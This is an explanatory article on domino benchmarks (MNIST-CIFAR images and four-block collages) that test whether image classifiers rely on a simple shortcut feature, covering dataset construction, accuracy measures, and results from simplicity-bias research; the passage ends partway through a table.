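# Domino benchmarks: two-part images that test whether a network relies on a shortcut

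## How a two-part image benchmark is built

A domino benchmark is a set of images that tests which of two clues an image classifier uses. Each image joins two unrelated pictures, usually a handwritten digit and a small photograph of a vehicle, and in the training images both pictures point to the same answer. The classifier, almost always a neural network in this literature, takes in pixels and returns one label from a short list. It can get every training image right by reading the digit, the vehicle, or some mixture of the two, and its training score would be the same in each case. The difference shows only when the designer tests the classifier on images where the two halves no longer go together. Most later work copies the version in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), which uses zeros and ones for the digits and automobiles and trucks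 for the vehicles.

Interest in these artificial images comes from failures on more realistic ones. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites the example of networks that seemed to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but turned out to rely on hospital-specific metal tokens. Such a token is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. The signs of disease in the lung are the core feature, which should predict the label wherever the classifier is used. The move to a new hospital is a distribution shift, which means that the test images come from a different mix of cases than the training images.

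The designer of a domino image put the shortcut there and knows which rows of pixels it occupies, whereas nobody has a full list of the shortcuts in X-rays. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) gives this control as the reason for using synthetic data alongside natural data. The drawback is that a truck is no more the true content of a domino image than the digit 1 is, so the vehicle counts as "core" only because the designer scores the test by it.

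### From three picture collections to one image

MNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. Fashion-MNIST has the same format but shows clothing, such as coats and dresses. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, including automobiles, trucks, ships and frogs.

The digit is the easy half of the image. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that the middle pixels are enough to tell a 0 from a 1, because a 1 has ink there and a 0 has a hole. Kirichenko and colleagues call this half linearly separable, meaning that one weighted sum of the pixel values, compared with a threshold, separates the two classes. The vehicle is the hard half because cars and trucks vary in colour, angle and background, and no such sum separates them well.

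The recipe of Shah and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Choose two classes from each source. They took digits 0 and 1 from MNIST, and automobiles and trucks from CIFAR-10.
2. Pad the digit. A border of two black pixels on every side turns 28 by 28 into 32 by 32.
3. Copy the grey values into the red, green and blue channels. The digit looks the same as before, but its array of numbers now has the same shape as a CIFAR-10 photograph.
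4. Stack the two. The result is 64 pixels high and 32 wide, with three channels, or 6,144 numbers in all.
5. Pair by label for training. Every 0 goes with an automobile, and that combination is the first class. Every 1 goes with a truck, and that is the second.
6. For testing, repeat the first four steps with pictures that training did not use, and pair them by a different rule.

The last step creates the distribution shift by changing only how the two halves are paired. Each half on its own has the same statistics as before, with the same kinds of zeros and ones and the same kinds of cars and trucks.

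Shah and colleagues report a dataset of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training photographs per class, so a two-class set that large has to use each photograph about five times, with different digits. Other versions are much smaller, so two papers that report results "on Dominoes" may have trained their networks on very different numbers of images. *HSFM* (2026), which proposes a way to retrain classifiers against shortcuts, lists 7,980 training images and 1,998 validation images, together just under the 10,000 car and truck photographs in CIFAR-10's training set.

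Most of the other design choices can vary too. Shah and colleagues also built a version with digits 1 and 4 and another with airplanes and ships. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the digits 0 and 1 on top and used cars and trucks, coats and dresses, or the digits 7 and 9 on the bottom. *HSFM* puts the digit below the photograph, which doesn't affect the arithmetic that follows.

Some versions also vary the number of classes, how often the easy half matches the label, or the number of shortcuts. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) uses all ten classes and always pairs digit *i* with CIFAR-10 class *i* in training. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) describes a set with two labels, one covering four kinds of vehicle and the other four kinds of animal. The easy half is an MNIST digit or a Fashion-MNIST garment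 and matches the label only 75% of the time. A red or green tint adds a second shortcut, with a strength of 85%, 90% or 95%.

### How often the halves agree

Papers report the agreement between the halves as a percentage and call it correlation, which can mislead readers who know the word from statistics. A "95% correlation" means that the two halves point to the same label in 95% of the images. If that share is *p* and both classes are equally common in both halves, the statistical correlation coefficient is 2*p* − 1. A "95% correlation" is then a coefficient of 0.90, and a "50% correlation" is a coefficient of zero, which means that the label of one half doesn't help predict the label of the other.

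The mix rate, *m* = 1 − *p*, is the fraction of images whose halves conflict. Some papers instead report *p*, called the spurious ratio.

The vehicle always determines the label. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks at correlation strengths of 100%, 99% and 95%. For a training set of 50,000 images split equally between the classes, those strengths give the following counts.

| Digit | Vehicle and label | 100% | 99% | 95% |
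|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | automobile | 25,000 | 24,750 | 23,750 |
| 1 | truck | 25,000 | 24,750 | 23,750 |
| 1 | automobile | 0 | 250 | 1,250 |
| 0 | truck | 0 | 250 | 1,250 |
| Conflicting images in total | | 0 | 500 | 2,500 |

Researchers call the four combinations groups. The two large ones are the majority groups, and the two small ones, where the halves conflict, are the minority groups. The split in *HSFM* has 3,592 images in each majority group and 398 in each minority group, so *p* = 90%.

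The table also gives the training score of a classifier that uses only the digit. It gets every majority image right and every minority image wrong, so it scores 100%, 99% or 95%. In the first column, using the vehicle as well can't improve the score, and the training images don't determine which half is meant to count. In the second, a network that ignores vehicles misclassifies 500 of the 50,000 images. These errors are some evidence that the digit is the wrong feature to use, but they don't force the network to learn what a truck looks like, since a large network can also memorise the 500 exceptions individually.

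### Three ways to pair the test images

The designer can set the mix rate of the test images as freely as that of the training images, and three settings matter most.

When the halves are aligned (*m* = 0), the test images follow the same rule as completely correlated training images, so they provide the ordinary test of whether a network has learned anything.

With the easy half random (*m* = 0.5), the digit carries no information about the label. Pagliardini and colleagues put a randomly picked 0 or 1 on top of each test picture and label the picture by its bottom half. Kirichenko and colleagues put equal numbers of images in all four groups, and so does *HSFM*, with 490 in each. Shah and colleagues describe a general procedure that replaces one half of an image with the same half of another image drawn at random and keeps the original label. If the two classes are equally common, all these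 methods produce groups of equal size, apart from sampling noise. With 10,000 random draws, the share of aligned images typically differs from 50% by about half a percentage point.

The definition of Shah and colleagues also allows the reverse test, which randomises the vehicle and keeps the digit matched to the label. A classifier that uses only the digit then keeps its full accuracy, while one that uses only the vehicle drops to 50%. Running both tests on one network shows whether it relies on the digit and, if so, whether it relies on the digit alone.

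When the halves always conflict (*m* = 1), the digit always indicates the wrong answer. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), a comparison of training algorithms, uses this type of test, but not on domino images. Its training images are digits with a small coloured patch in the corner, red for one class and green for the other, and the colours are swapped in the test images.

### What each classifier would score

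Let *a* be a classifier's accuracy on aligned images and *c* its accuracy on conflicting ones. On a test set with mix rate *m* its accuracy is

(1 − *m*) × *a* + *m* × *c*.

A classifier that reads only the digit, and reads it perfectly, has *a* = 1 and *c* = 0. It therefore scores 1 − *m*, which is 100% on aligned halves, 50% on random ones and 0% on conflicting ones. A classifier that reads only the vehicle is unaffected by how the halves are paired. If it recognises 95% of vehicles, then *a* and *c* are both 0.95 and it scores 95% on all three sets.

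Many papers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest of the accuracies on the four groups. The next table adds it, along with two useless classifiers for comparison. The vehicle reader in the second row is equally accurate on cars and trucks.

| Classifier | Aligned | Easy half random | Always conflicting | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the digit, perfectly | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
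| Reads only the vehicle, 95% right | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always answers "truck" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Two papers report different accuracies for the behaviour in the first row because they use different measures. For networks with standard training on completely correlated digits and vehicles, Pagliardini and colleagues report a test accuracy of 50.0%, while Kirichenko and colleagues report 0% for the same kind of data. The first figure is an average over images with random digits, and the second is the accuracy on the worst of four equal groups. A network that follows the digit gets two of those groups entirely right and two entirely wrong, so its average is 50% and its minimum is 0%.

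Pagliardini and colleagues describe their scores as close to random guessing, but a classifier that reads only the digit would also score 50%, because it follows a fixed rule that is wrong on half the images. Worst-group accuracy separates the two, since random guessing gets about 50% and the digit reader gets 0%. A classifier that labels every image "truck" also gets 0%, so the aligned score is needed as well. Of the three, only the digit reader gets 100% on it.

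With Fashion-MNIST as the hard half, Pagliardini and colleagues report 52.9% accuracy for standard training. If that network classified every aligned image correctly, the same formula gives 5.8% accuracy on the conflicting images, so its worst-group accuracy was at most 5.8%.

If the average accuracy over four equal-sized groups is *A*, the worst group's accuracy lies between 4*A* − 3 (or zero, if that is negative) and *A*. For example, if the average is 90%, the worst group's accuracy can be anywhere from 60% to 90%.

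Middling average accuracies are the hardest to interpret. Suppose two networks both score 75% when the digit is chosen at random. One might use only the vehicle and classify 75% of both aligned and conflicting images correctly. This network doesn't rely on the shortcut but is poor at recognizing vehicles, and it would score 75% on any pairing. The other might classify every aligned image correctly but follow the digit on half of the conflicting ones, so its accuracy would fall to 50% if every test image conflicted.

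A score is also hard to interpret without its floor, which is the score a network would get by reading only the shortcut. In the patch experiment of *The Rich and the Simple*, a small network trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, scored 66.6%. Every patch in this test pointed to the wrong class, so a network that read only the patch would have scored 0%, and this one must have used the digit shapes in most cases. On a test with random patches, the floor would be 50%, and 66.6% would be only a modest gain. The same network would have scored about 83% on that test if it were perfect on images whose patches pointed to the right class. In the ten-class set, a random digit matches the photograph one time in ten, so a network that reads only the digit scores 10%.

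Designers usually also set aside a validation set, which they use to choose between trained models or to tune a method's settings. Pagliardini and colleagues randomise the digit in the validation images as well as in the test images, and they pick the better of their two models by its validation score. Kirichenko and colleagues reserve 20% of the training data for a validation set with groups of equal size. So even when the two halves always agree in the training images, the experimenters have labelled images that show which half determines the label. How much a method benefits from these images varies between papers, which matters when comparing their results.

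### Blanking out one half

To test a network without conflict between the two halves, Kirichenko and colleagues replace the digit half with solid black and measure how well the network classifies what is left. A network that has learned vehicle features should be able to use them, since no digit points to the wrong class. A network that relies only on the digit gives the same answer for every image, because the black half never changes. Its accuracy is therefore 50% on average and 0% on one of the two vehicle classes.

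A black square is not a neutral input. Kirichenko and colleagues note that a 1 usually has fewer white pixels than a 0, so the network may treat an empty square as a faint 1.

An invented example shows how blanking the digit can distort the result. Suppose a network adds up evidence from the two halves and answers "truck" when the total is above zero. A 1 contributes +5 and a 0 contributes −5, while a truck contributes +1 and an automobile −1. On conflicting images the digit always outweighs the vehicle, so accuracy is 0%. Now suppose the digit is replaced with black. If black contributes nothing, the vehicle alone determines the answer and the network is always right. If black contributes +2, the total is +3 for a truck and +1 for an automobile, so the network answers "truck" to both and gets every automobile wrong, even though its knowledge of vehicles is the same.

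Adding up is a simplification, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that it approximates a real network well on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Partly because of this weakness in the blanked test, they also use decoding. They train a simple new classifier on the network's internal features, with all four groups equally represented, and measure how well it recovers the hard half's class. In the invented example, that classifier could learn to discount the +2 and so recover the vehicle's class.

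## The 2020 MNIST-CIFAR experiment: networks that used only the digit

Until 2020, researchers mostly saw simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple rules, as helpful. A large network can memorise a training set even when the labels are random, so it could also fit real images with a complicated rule that fails on every new image. Networks usually don't do this, and a common explanation was that simplicity bias leads them to simple rules, which carry over better to new data.

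*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) gives evidence for one version of this idea. Its experiment divides the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and compares a deep network with shallower ones over the course of training. The conjecture is that a simple classifier could capture everything the deep network learns about the labels early in training, and that the network later learns more complex patterns without losing this simple part. In the experiment, the simple part stayed level even after the deep network had begun to overfit. This account leaves open what happens when a simple rule already classifies every training image correctly, since no training errors remain to push the network toward a more complex rule.

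Shah and colleagues started from a different problem with the optimistic view, which was that the setting used to explain the success of neural networks could not also produce their failures. Earlier proofs had shown that linear networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, on data that a straight boundary can separate, converge to the maximum-margin classifier. The boundary of this classifier lies as far as possible from the nearest training points, so small changes to an input rarely push it across. Real networks, however, are easy to fool with small changes, and they often fail when the source of the data changes. To account for both the success and the failures, Shah and colleagues wanted data with several predictive features of known difficulty.

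Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues had already built datasets with planted clues in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). In one, they added a single pixel to each MNIST training image, whose position indicated the class, and left it out of the test images. A ResNet, a standard image network, made no errors in training but misclassified 73.8% of the test images. In a second version, each digit class had its own type of background texture in training and a random one in testing. The test error rate was 87.8%, close to the 90% expected from guessing among ten digits. Jacobsen and colleagues attributed these failures to the usual training objective, which does not reward a network for using more evidence than it needs to predict the training labels.

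*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) used images of shapes with varying colours and textures. When two of these attributes both predicted the label perfectly, one was always much easier than the other to decode from the trained network. Colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The order was the same before any training. In a separate dataset of binary numbers, an easy feature sometimes suppressed a harder one that predicted the label more reliably.

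### Counting the pieces of a decision boundary

For their image experiments, Hermann and Lampinen ranked features by how available they were in an untrained network. Shah and colleagues wanted a ranking that depends only on the data. They define one feature as simpler than another if a decision boundary needs fewer linear pieces to reach the best accuracy possible from that feature.

Each basic feature is a single number. In a linear feature, the positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and the negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so one cut at zero separates them. In a slab feature, the two classes alternate in bands along the number line. With three bands, the negative examples are in the middle and the positive ones are on either side, so a classifier needs two cuts. In a noisy linear feature, some examples fall in the gap around zero, where their position doesn't indicate their label.

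| Feature | Pieces needed | Best accuracy from this feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 100% |
| Linear, with 10% of examples in the gap | 1 | 95% |
| Slab with 3 bands | 2 | 100% |
| Slab with 5 bands | 4 | 100% |
| Slab with 7 bands | 6 | 100% |

The accuracy in the second row is 95% because a classifier still gets half of the examples in the gap right by luck.

Shah and colleagues combine these features into examples that each contain fifty numbers by default. One dataset has a linear feature and 49 five-band slabs. Another has one five-band slab and 49 seven-band slabs. The simplest feature in this second dataset is not linear, so they can distinguish a bias towards the simplest available feature from a bias towards straight boundaries. They also rotate the data at random so that no single input to the network corresponds to a single feature.

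MNIST-CIFAR is the image version of the first dataset, with the digit half corresponding to the linear feature and the vehicle half to the slabs. This is an analogy, because nobody has counted how many linear pieces it takes to separate photographs of cars from photographs of trucks. The digit is treated as the simpler feature because, in practice, digits are much easier to classify than vehicles. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) write in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that early work relied on semi-synthetic images such as MNIST-CIFAR because the field lacked a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They supply one for networks with a single hidden layer.

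The published dataset size, 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, would require using each vehicle photograph about five times. Shah and colleagues' dataset appendix doesn't mention reuse. These are also the exact sizes of the full ten-class CIFAR-10 training and test sets, so the figures may describe the source collection. If each photograph appears only once, there are 10,000 training images and about 2,000 test images. Either way, the car and truck photographs were enough to train a good vehicle classifier, which a separate check with one of the networks confirmed.

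### Shuffling one half at a time

To find out which half of the image a network uses, Shah and colleagues apply the shuffling test described earlier to each half in turn. They write *S* for the set of pixels in the digit half and call the network's accuracy when the digits are shuffled the *S*-randomised accuracy. The *S*ᶜ-randomised accuracy is the accuracy when the vehicle half, *S*ᶜ, is shuffled instead.

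A network that uses only the digit should lose accuracy only when the digits are shuffled. Accuracy records only which side of the threshold a score falls on, so Shah and colleagues look at the scores themselves, called logits, and at how well the scores rank the images. They measure the ranking by AUC, which they define as the area under the precision-recall curve. With two equally common classes, a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a ranking unrelated to the label has an AUC of about 0.5.

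The hypothetical network described earlier, in which the digit counts for five points and the vehicle for one, shows why the extra measures help. It outputs "truck" when its total score is positive.

| Images | Truck class scores | Automobile class scores | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +6 | −6 | 100% | 1 |
| Digits shuffled | +6 or −4 | +4 or −6 | 50% | about 0.8 |
| Vehicles shuffled | +6 or +4 | −6 or −4 | 100% | 1 |

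This network makes some use of the vehicle, although its accuracy alone suggests that it uses only the digit. The AUC with shuffled digits shows that trucks still tend to score higher than automobiles with the same digit. Shuffling the vehicles also changes half of the scores by two points.

Shah and colleagues trained four convolutional networks then in common use: MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. All four reached essentially perfect accuracy on ordinary test images. The next table gives the AUC with shuffled digits for the main dataset and the two variants with other classes.

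| Network | Digits 0/1, automobile/truck | Digits 1/4, automobile/truck | Digits 0/1, airplane/ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| ResNet50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

With the vehicle photographs shuffled, the AUC was 1.00 in all twelve cases. The distribution of scores also stayed essentially the same, whereas shuffling the digits scattered each class's scores across both ends of the range. This is the pattern expected from a network that uses only the digit.

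Shah and colleagues conclude that the networks relied exclusively on the digit and were invariant to the vehicle. The results almost fully support this. None of the twelve values is below 0.50 and eight are above it, so a few networks may have made faint use of the photograph. Any such use was far weaker than in the invented network, where the digit counts five times as much as the vehicle. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* reports that a network trained on all ten classes, with labels taken from the photographs, also relied mainly on the digits.

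To check that the networks could have learned the vehicles, Shah and colleagues trained GoogLeNet on the photographs alone, and it reached 95.4% accuracy. The same architecture ignored the vehicles when a digit was present. The digit is the easier clue and, on ordinary test images, also a slightly better one. A classifier that reads digits is right almost every time on these images, while one that reads vehicles is wrong on about one in twenty.

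The training procedure may also have contributed. Shah and colleagues allowed up to 500 passes through the data but stopped training once the loss fell below 0.01. A network that classifies the digits with high confidence can reach that loss without learning anything about the vehicles. It is unclear how much this affected the image results, but much longer runs in the synthetic experiments had the same outcome.

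A network that uses only the digit is just as confident when the vehicle conflicts with the digit as when the two agree. Shah and colleagues point out that methods that detect unfamiliar inputs by looking for unusual scores or low confidence may fail here, since changing only the vehicle half doesn't change the network's output.

### The same pattern in synthetic data

Shah and colleagues could vary the conditions more freely with the slab datasets, on which they trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. All of the networks used only the simplest feature. The AUC fell to about 0.5 when they randomised that feature, but stayed at 1.00 when they randomised all the others at once. The result was the same when the simplest feature was a five-band slab, so the bias does not depend on having a linear feature.

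Increasing the number of complex features did not make the networks use them. In one test, the data had one linear feature and 249 slabs, and a network with 2,000 hidden units still used only the linear feature. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature and kept the number of examples the same, the networks learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

They also tested whether a network would keep using the slabs if it learned them first. They trained a network on data that contained only seven-band slabs, then blended its weights with random ones in varying proportions and used each blend as the starting point for training on data that also had a linear feature. When at least half of the blend was random, the trained network used only the linear feature. With a larger share of pretrained weights, it still used the slabs, though much less than before. Even a network that started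 with only the pretrained weights, and so could already classify the data by the slabs, came to rely partly on the linear feature.

### Why gradient descent favours the linear feature

Shah and colleagues prove a version of the result for a small network and very simple data. Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and a list of *d* numbers.

- The first number is the linear feature and equals *y*.
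- The second is a three-band slab. It is 0 for negative examples, and +1 or −1 with equal probability for positive ones.
- The remaining *d* − 2 numbers are random noise.

The network has one hidden layer of *k* units. Each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Training changes only the weights going into these units. The weight *v* that connects each unit to the output stays fixed at either +1/√*k* or −1/√*k*. The theorem also assumes small random starting weights, a large *d*, and a training set of at least the order of *d*² examples. The loss is the hinge loss, which is zero for any example that the network classifies correctly with a score of magnitude 1 or more.

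Under these assumptions, a short run of gradient descent almost certainly produces a network that makes very few errors on new data. Its weights on the linear feature are about 2/√*k* in size. Its weights on the slab feature are smaller by a factor of at least order √*d* and have barely moved from their starting values. A maximum-margin network of the same form would give the two features equal weight.

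This happens because of how the examples combine. In each step, every example that activates a hidden unit adds to each of the unit's weights an amount proportional to *y* times the corresponding input. For a unit with a positive *v*, the amounts are as follows.

| Type of example | Share of data | Push on the linear weight | Push on the slab weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, slab at +1 | 25% | +1 | +1 |
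| Positive, slab at −1 | 25% | +1 | −1 |
| Negative, slab at 0 | 50% | +1 | 0 |
| Average | | +1 | 0 |

Every example pushes the linear weight in the same direction, while the pushes on the slab weight cancel. At the start of training, the noise inputs largely determine which examples activate a unit, so about half the examples of each type activate it. With step size *η*, the linear weight moves by about *ηv*/2 per step and reaches 2*v* after 4/*η* steps.

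The cancellation on the slab weight is imperfect because a unit with a slightly positive slab weight is active on slightly more of the +1 examples than of the −1 examples. This leaves a small net push, but the push is proportional to the slab weight, which starts out tiny. The upper limit that Shah and colleagues derive for the slab weight grows by a factor of 1 + *η*/4 per step, or at most about 2.7 over 4/*η* steps. By then the typical example has a score close to 1 and the hinge loss is almost zero, so further training does little to make the network learn anything else.

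Two hidden units, one responding to +1 and the other to −1, would be enough for such a network to use a slab. But the slab becomes useful only once these units have specialised in opposite directions, and the network has usually eliminated its errors using the linear feature before that can happen.

In the data covered by the proof, the two classes are 2 apart on the linear feature and only 1 apart on the slab. Shah and colleagues state that the result holds even when the linear gap is much the smaller of the two, but the printed proof does not cover that case. The cancellation argument suggests why it should be true, since a smaller linear value makes each push weaker but the pushes still all point the same way. A bigger limitation is that the theorem applies to one hidden layer and a single slab. The same mechanism may also operate in a DenseNet trained on domino images, but the theorem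 does not prove that it does.

### A perturbation that targets the digit

If a network depends on a single feature, an attacker should need to change only that feature to fool it. Shah and colleagues tested this with universal adversarial perturbations, small patterns of pixel changes that are computed once for the whole dataset and cause widespread errors when added to the images. They computed one for the DenseNet121 trained on MNIST-CIFAR, with a limit on the overall size of the change. The digit half of the image received 99.3% of the allowed change, most of it concentrated on a few pixels.

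The result was even more lopsided on the synthetic dataset with one linear feature and 49 slabs, where 99.6% of the budget went to the linear feature. A classifier that averaged over all fifty features would be much harder to attack, because the attacker would have to alter a large share of them to change the answer. With *d* features, the distance from an example to such a classifier's boundary grows like √*d*, while for a network that uses only one feature it stays constant.

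This experiment supports the shuffling results with a different method, one that does not re-pair the halves. It also suggests why a perturbation computed for one network often fools another. The fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks trained on the same slab data all had nearly the same perturbation, as expected if they had all learned the same simplest feature.

### Ensembles and adversarial training

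Shah and colleagues then tried two standard ways of making classifiers more reliable. One was an ensemble, which combines the answers of several independently trained networks. An ensemble helps when its networks make different mistakes, so it should work only if they learn different features.

"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" also reports tests of ensembles on two synthetic datasets. The first contained only five-band slabs, so all the features were equally simple, and networks with different random starting weights relied on different ones. Each network had about 75% accuracy because the training set was deliberately small. Combining five networks raised accuracy by roughly 15 percentage points, and combining ten raised it by roughly 20. The second dataset had noiseless seven-band slabs and a linear feature with 50% noise, which limits a classifier using it to 75% accuracy.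 Every network relied on the noisy linear feature and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%.

These results give good reason to expect that the networks in an ensemble of domino classifiers would all use only the digit, but Shah and colleagues did not report an ensemble experiment on these images.

The 2020 experiment also tried adversarial training on three networks, MobileNetV2, DenseNet121 and ResNet50. In this method, an algorithm alters each training image to make it as misleading as possible within a set limit, and the network learns to classify the altered version. Here, each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

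| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary test images | 99.9–100% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy on adversarially altered images | 0–0.1% | 98.1–99.1% |
| Accuracy with one half shuffled | 49.3–50.1% | 49.3–50.1% |

The networks became far more robust but still used only the digit. In the paper, the column with the last set of results is headed "CIFAR10-randomized", which appears to be a mistake. By the paper's own definition, a network that uses only the digit would still score about 100% after the vehicle images were shuffled, and a score of 50% would result from shuffling the digits instead.

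The limit of 0.3 per pixel makes this a weak test of whether adversarial training can counter simplicity bias. A change that large does little to hide a white digit on a black background, but it can erase most of the detail in a photograph. It is about ten times the change researchers usually use to attack CIFAR-10 classifiers, which is about 0.03. This makes the vehicle an unreliable clue during training, so adversarial training further encourages reliance on the digit.

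Shah and colleagues avoided this problem with a synthetic experiment in which the complex features were more robust than the simple ones. Each example had ten five-band slabs, whose classes were close together, and ten seven-band slabs, whose classes were three times as far apart. A classifier using only the simpler slabs can resist changes of up to 0.30, and one using all twenty features can resist changes of up to 0.62. Adversarial training produced networks that withstood changes of up to 0.25 by combining several of the simpler slabs. When the limit was 0.30 or more, the networks needed the seven-band slabs as well, but training failed and accuracy fell to 50%. Making the networks wider did not solve this. Adversarial training therefore made the networks rely on more of the simple features but never on a complex one.

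### When a 95% feature beats 100% features

In the experiments on complete correlation, a network that uses only the simplest feature loses no accuracy on ordinary test data, so Shah and colleagues also tested a case where the simplest feature is the less accurate one. They trained fully connected networks on data with a linear feature with 10% noise, which allows 95% accuracy, and 49 seven-band slabs, each of which allows 100%. The 40,000 training examples were enough for the same kinds of network to reach about 100% when the linear feature was absent.

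The researchers trained six network sizes, with one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 units. For each size, they tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, allowed up to 10 million updates, and kept the combination with the best validation accuracy. Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%. Randomising the linear feature reduced it to just under 50%, so the networks were not using the slabs.

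The networks' accuracy on the training data was between 98.4% and 99.9%, well above the 95% that the linear feature can provide, so they fit most of the examples that the linear feature gets wrong. They did this by memorising those examples, since a network that had learned even one slab would also have done well on the test set. The errors left by the linear feature did lead the networks to learn something more, but what they learned did not help on new data.

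This result most directly contradicts the older view of simplicity bias, because accuracy drops without any change between training and test data. Shah and colleagues showed it only for synthetic data. In their domino images the digit always matched the vehicle in training, so the 2020 experiment does not show how a network would behave if the digit were right 95% of the time and the vehicle were always right.

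Shah and colleagues assign the label to the whole domino image and treat neither half as the correct one. When they shuffle the digits, the label stays with the vehicle, and vice versa. They hypothesize that the misleading features in real data tend to be the simple ones. If so, a network that reads only the digit would illustrate what goes wrong in practice.

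## Four-part collages and the information missing from the training set (2021)

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) extended the two-part MNIST-CIFAR images to four blocks, arranged two by two, which they call collages. These give a network three alternatives to the MNIST digit, of different difficulty, instead of one. The first block is an MNIST digit, 0 or 1. The second is a 0 or 1 from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The third is a pullover or a coat from Fashion-MNIST, and the fourth is an automobile or a truck from CIFAR-10. In the training images, all four blocks point to the same label.

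Teney and colleagues convert every picture to greyscale and shrink the finished collage to 16 by 16 pixels, which leaves 8 by 8 for each block. They make 51,200 training collages from randomly drawn pictures, so the same picture can appear in several.

There are four test sets of 10,240 collages. In each set, a different block still matches the label, and each of the other three blocks shows one of its two classes at random. A network that uses only the MNIST digit should score close to 100% on one test set and 50% on the other three. The collages have no single core feature, because each block matches the label in one of the test sets.

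In a shuffled version, the blocks change position from one collage to the next, so researchers can check whether a method depends on a fixed layout. The 2021 experiments use the fixed order. Ecosyste.ms' *Collages dataset*, a copy of the dataset's public description, also lists a two-block version with only MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures.

### Accuracy ceilings

Even a network that relies on the vehicle will often be wrong, because each block is only 8 by 8 grey pixels. To measure this, Teney and colleagues built four more training sets, each with one informative block and three random ones. On each set, they trained the same small network, which had two hidden layers of 16 units and took raw pixels as input. Its accuracy was 99.7% with the MNIST digit, 89.7% with the house number, 77.4% with the clothing and 68.7% with the vehicle.

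On the vehicle test, the floor is 50% and the ceiling 68.7%, so a score of 61.7% is 63% of the way from one to the other. Without knowing the ceiling, a reader could mistake this score for a near failure.

The ceilings depend on the network and the picture size. In the 2020 experiment, GoogLeNet reached 95.4% on full-size colour photographs of the same vehicles. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) measured the ceilings again for two other set-ups.

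| Set-up | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, small network on pixels | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 2022, smaller network on smoother pixels | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |
| 2022, small network on features from a pretrained ResNet-18 | 100.0% | 98.0% | 92.3% | 89.9% |

Nor are they strict limits. One method in the 2022 experiments scored 81.4% on clothing, slightly above the ceiling of 80.8%.

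### Thirty-two networks that all read the digit

Teney and colleagues first trained 32 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The best score among the 32 on each test set was 99.7% for the MNIST digit, 50.0% for the house number, 51.2% for the clothing and 50.1% for the vehicle. They repeated the experiment five times, and in every run all the networks used only the digit.

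They also tried four standard regularisers, which change training to discourage a network from fitting its data in extreme ways. Two penalise strong reactions to small pixel changes, and a third, spectral decoupling, penalises large output scores. With these three, the best scores on the harder blocks stayed between 49.8% and 50.7%.

The fourth was dropout, which blanks out random pixels during training. It gave 54.8% on house numbers, 52.9% on clothing and 54.9% on vehicles. With 10,240 test images, a difference of almost five points from chance is too large to be noise, although Teney and colleagues write that none of these networks ever beat chance. A likely reason for the difference is that the other blocks become slightly useful when half of the digit's pixels are missing. On vehicles, dropout closed about a quarter of the gap between chance and the ceiling.

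### Penalising networks that respond to the same pixels

The method that Teney and colleagues propose trains many networks at once and penalises pairs that respond to the same pixels. It uses the input gradient, a list with one number per pixel. Each number gives the rate at which the network's score for its predicted class changes as that pixel gets brighter. For two networks with scores *g*₁ and *g*₂, the similarity at a training image *x* is

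*δ*(*x*) = ∇*g*₁(*x*) · ∇*g*₂(*x*).

The dot means that the two numbers for each pixel are multiplied and the products added up. Training then minimises

(classification losses of all the networks) + *λ* × (sum of *δ* over all pairs of networks and all training images),

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

An invented example with two classifiers shows the effect. Each image is represented by two numbers, *d* for the digit and *v* for the vehicle. Each number is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the two are always equal in training. The first classifier's score is *d*, so its gradient is (1, 0). The second classifier could be any of the following.

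| Second classifier's score | Gradient | *δ* with the first | Score when *d* = +1 and *v* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* | (1, 0) | 1 | +1 |
| (*d* + *v*)/2 | (½, ½) | ½ | 0 |
| *v* | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| 2*v* − *d* | (−1, 2) | −1 | −3 |

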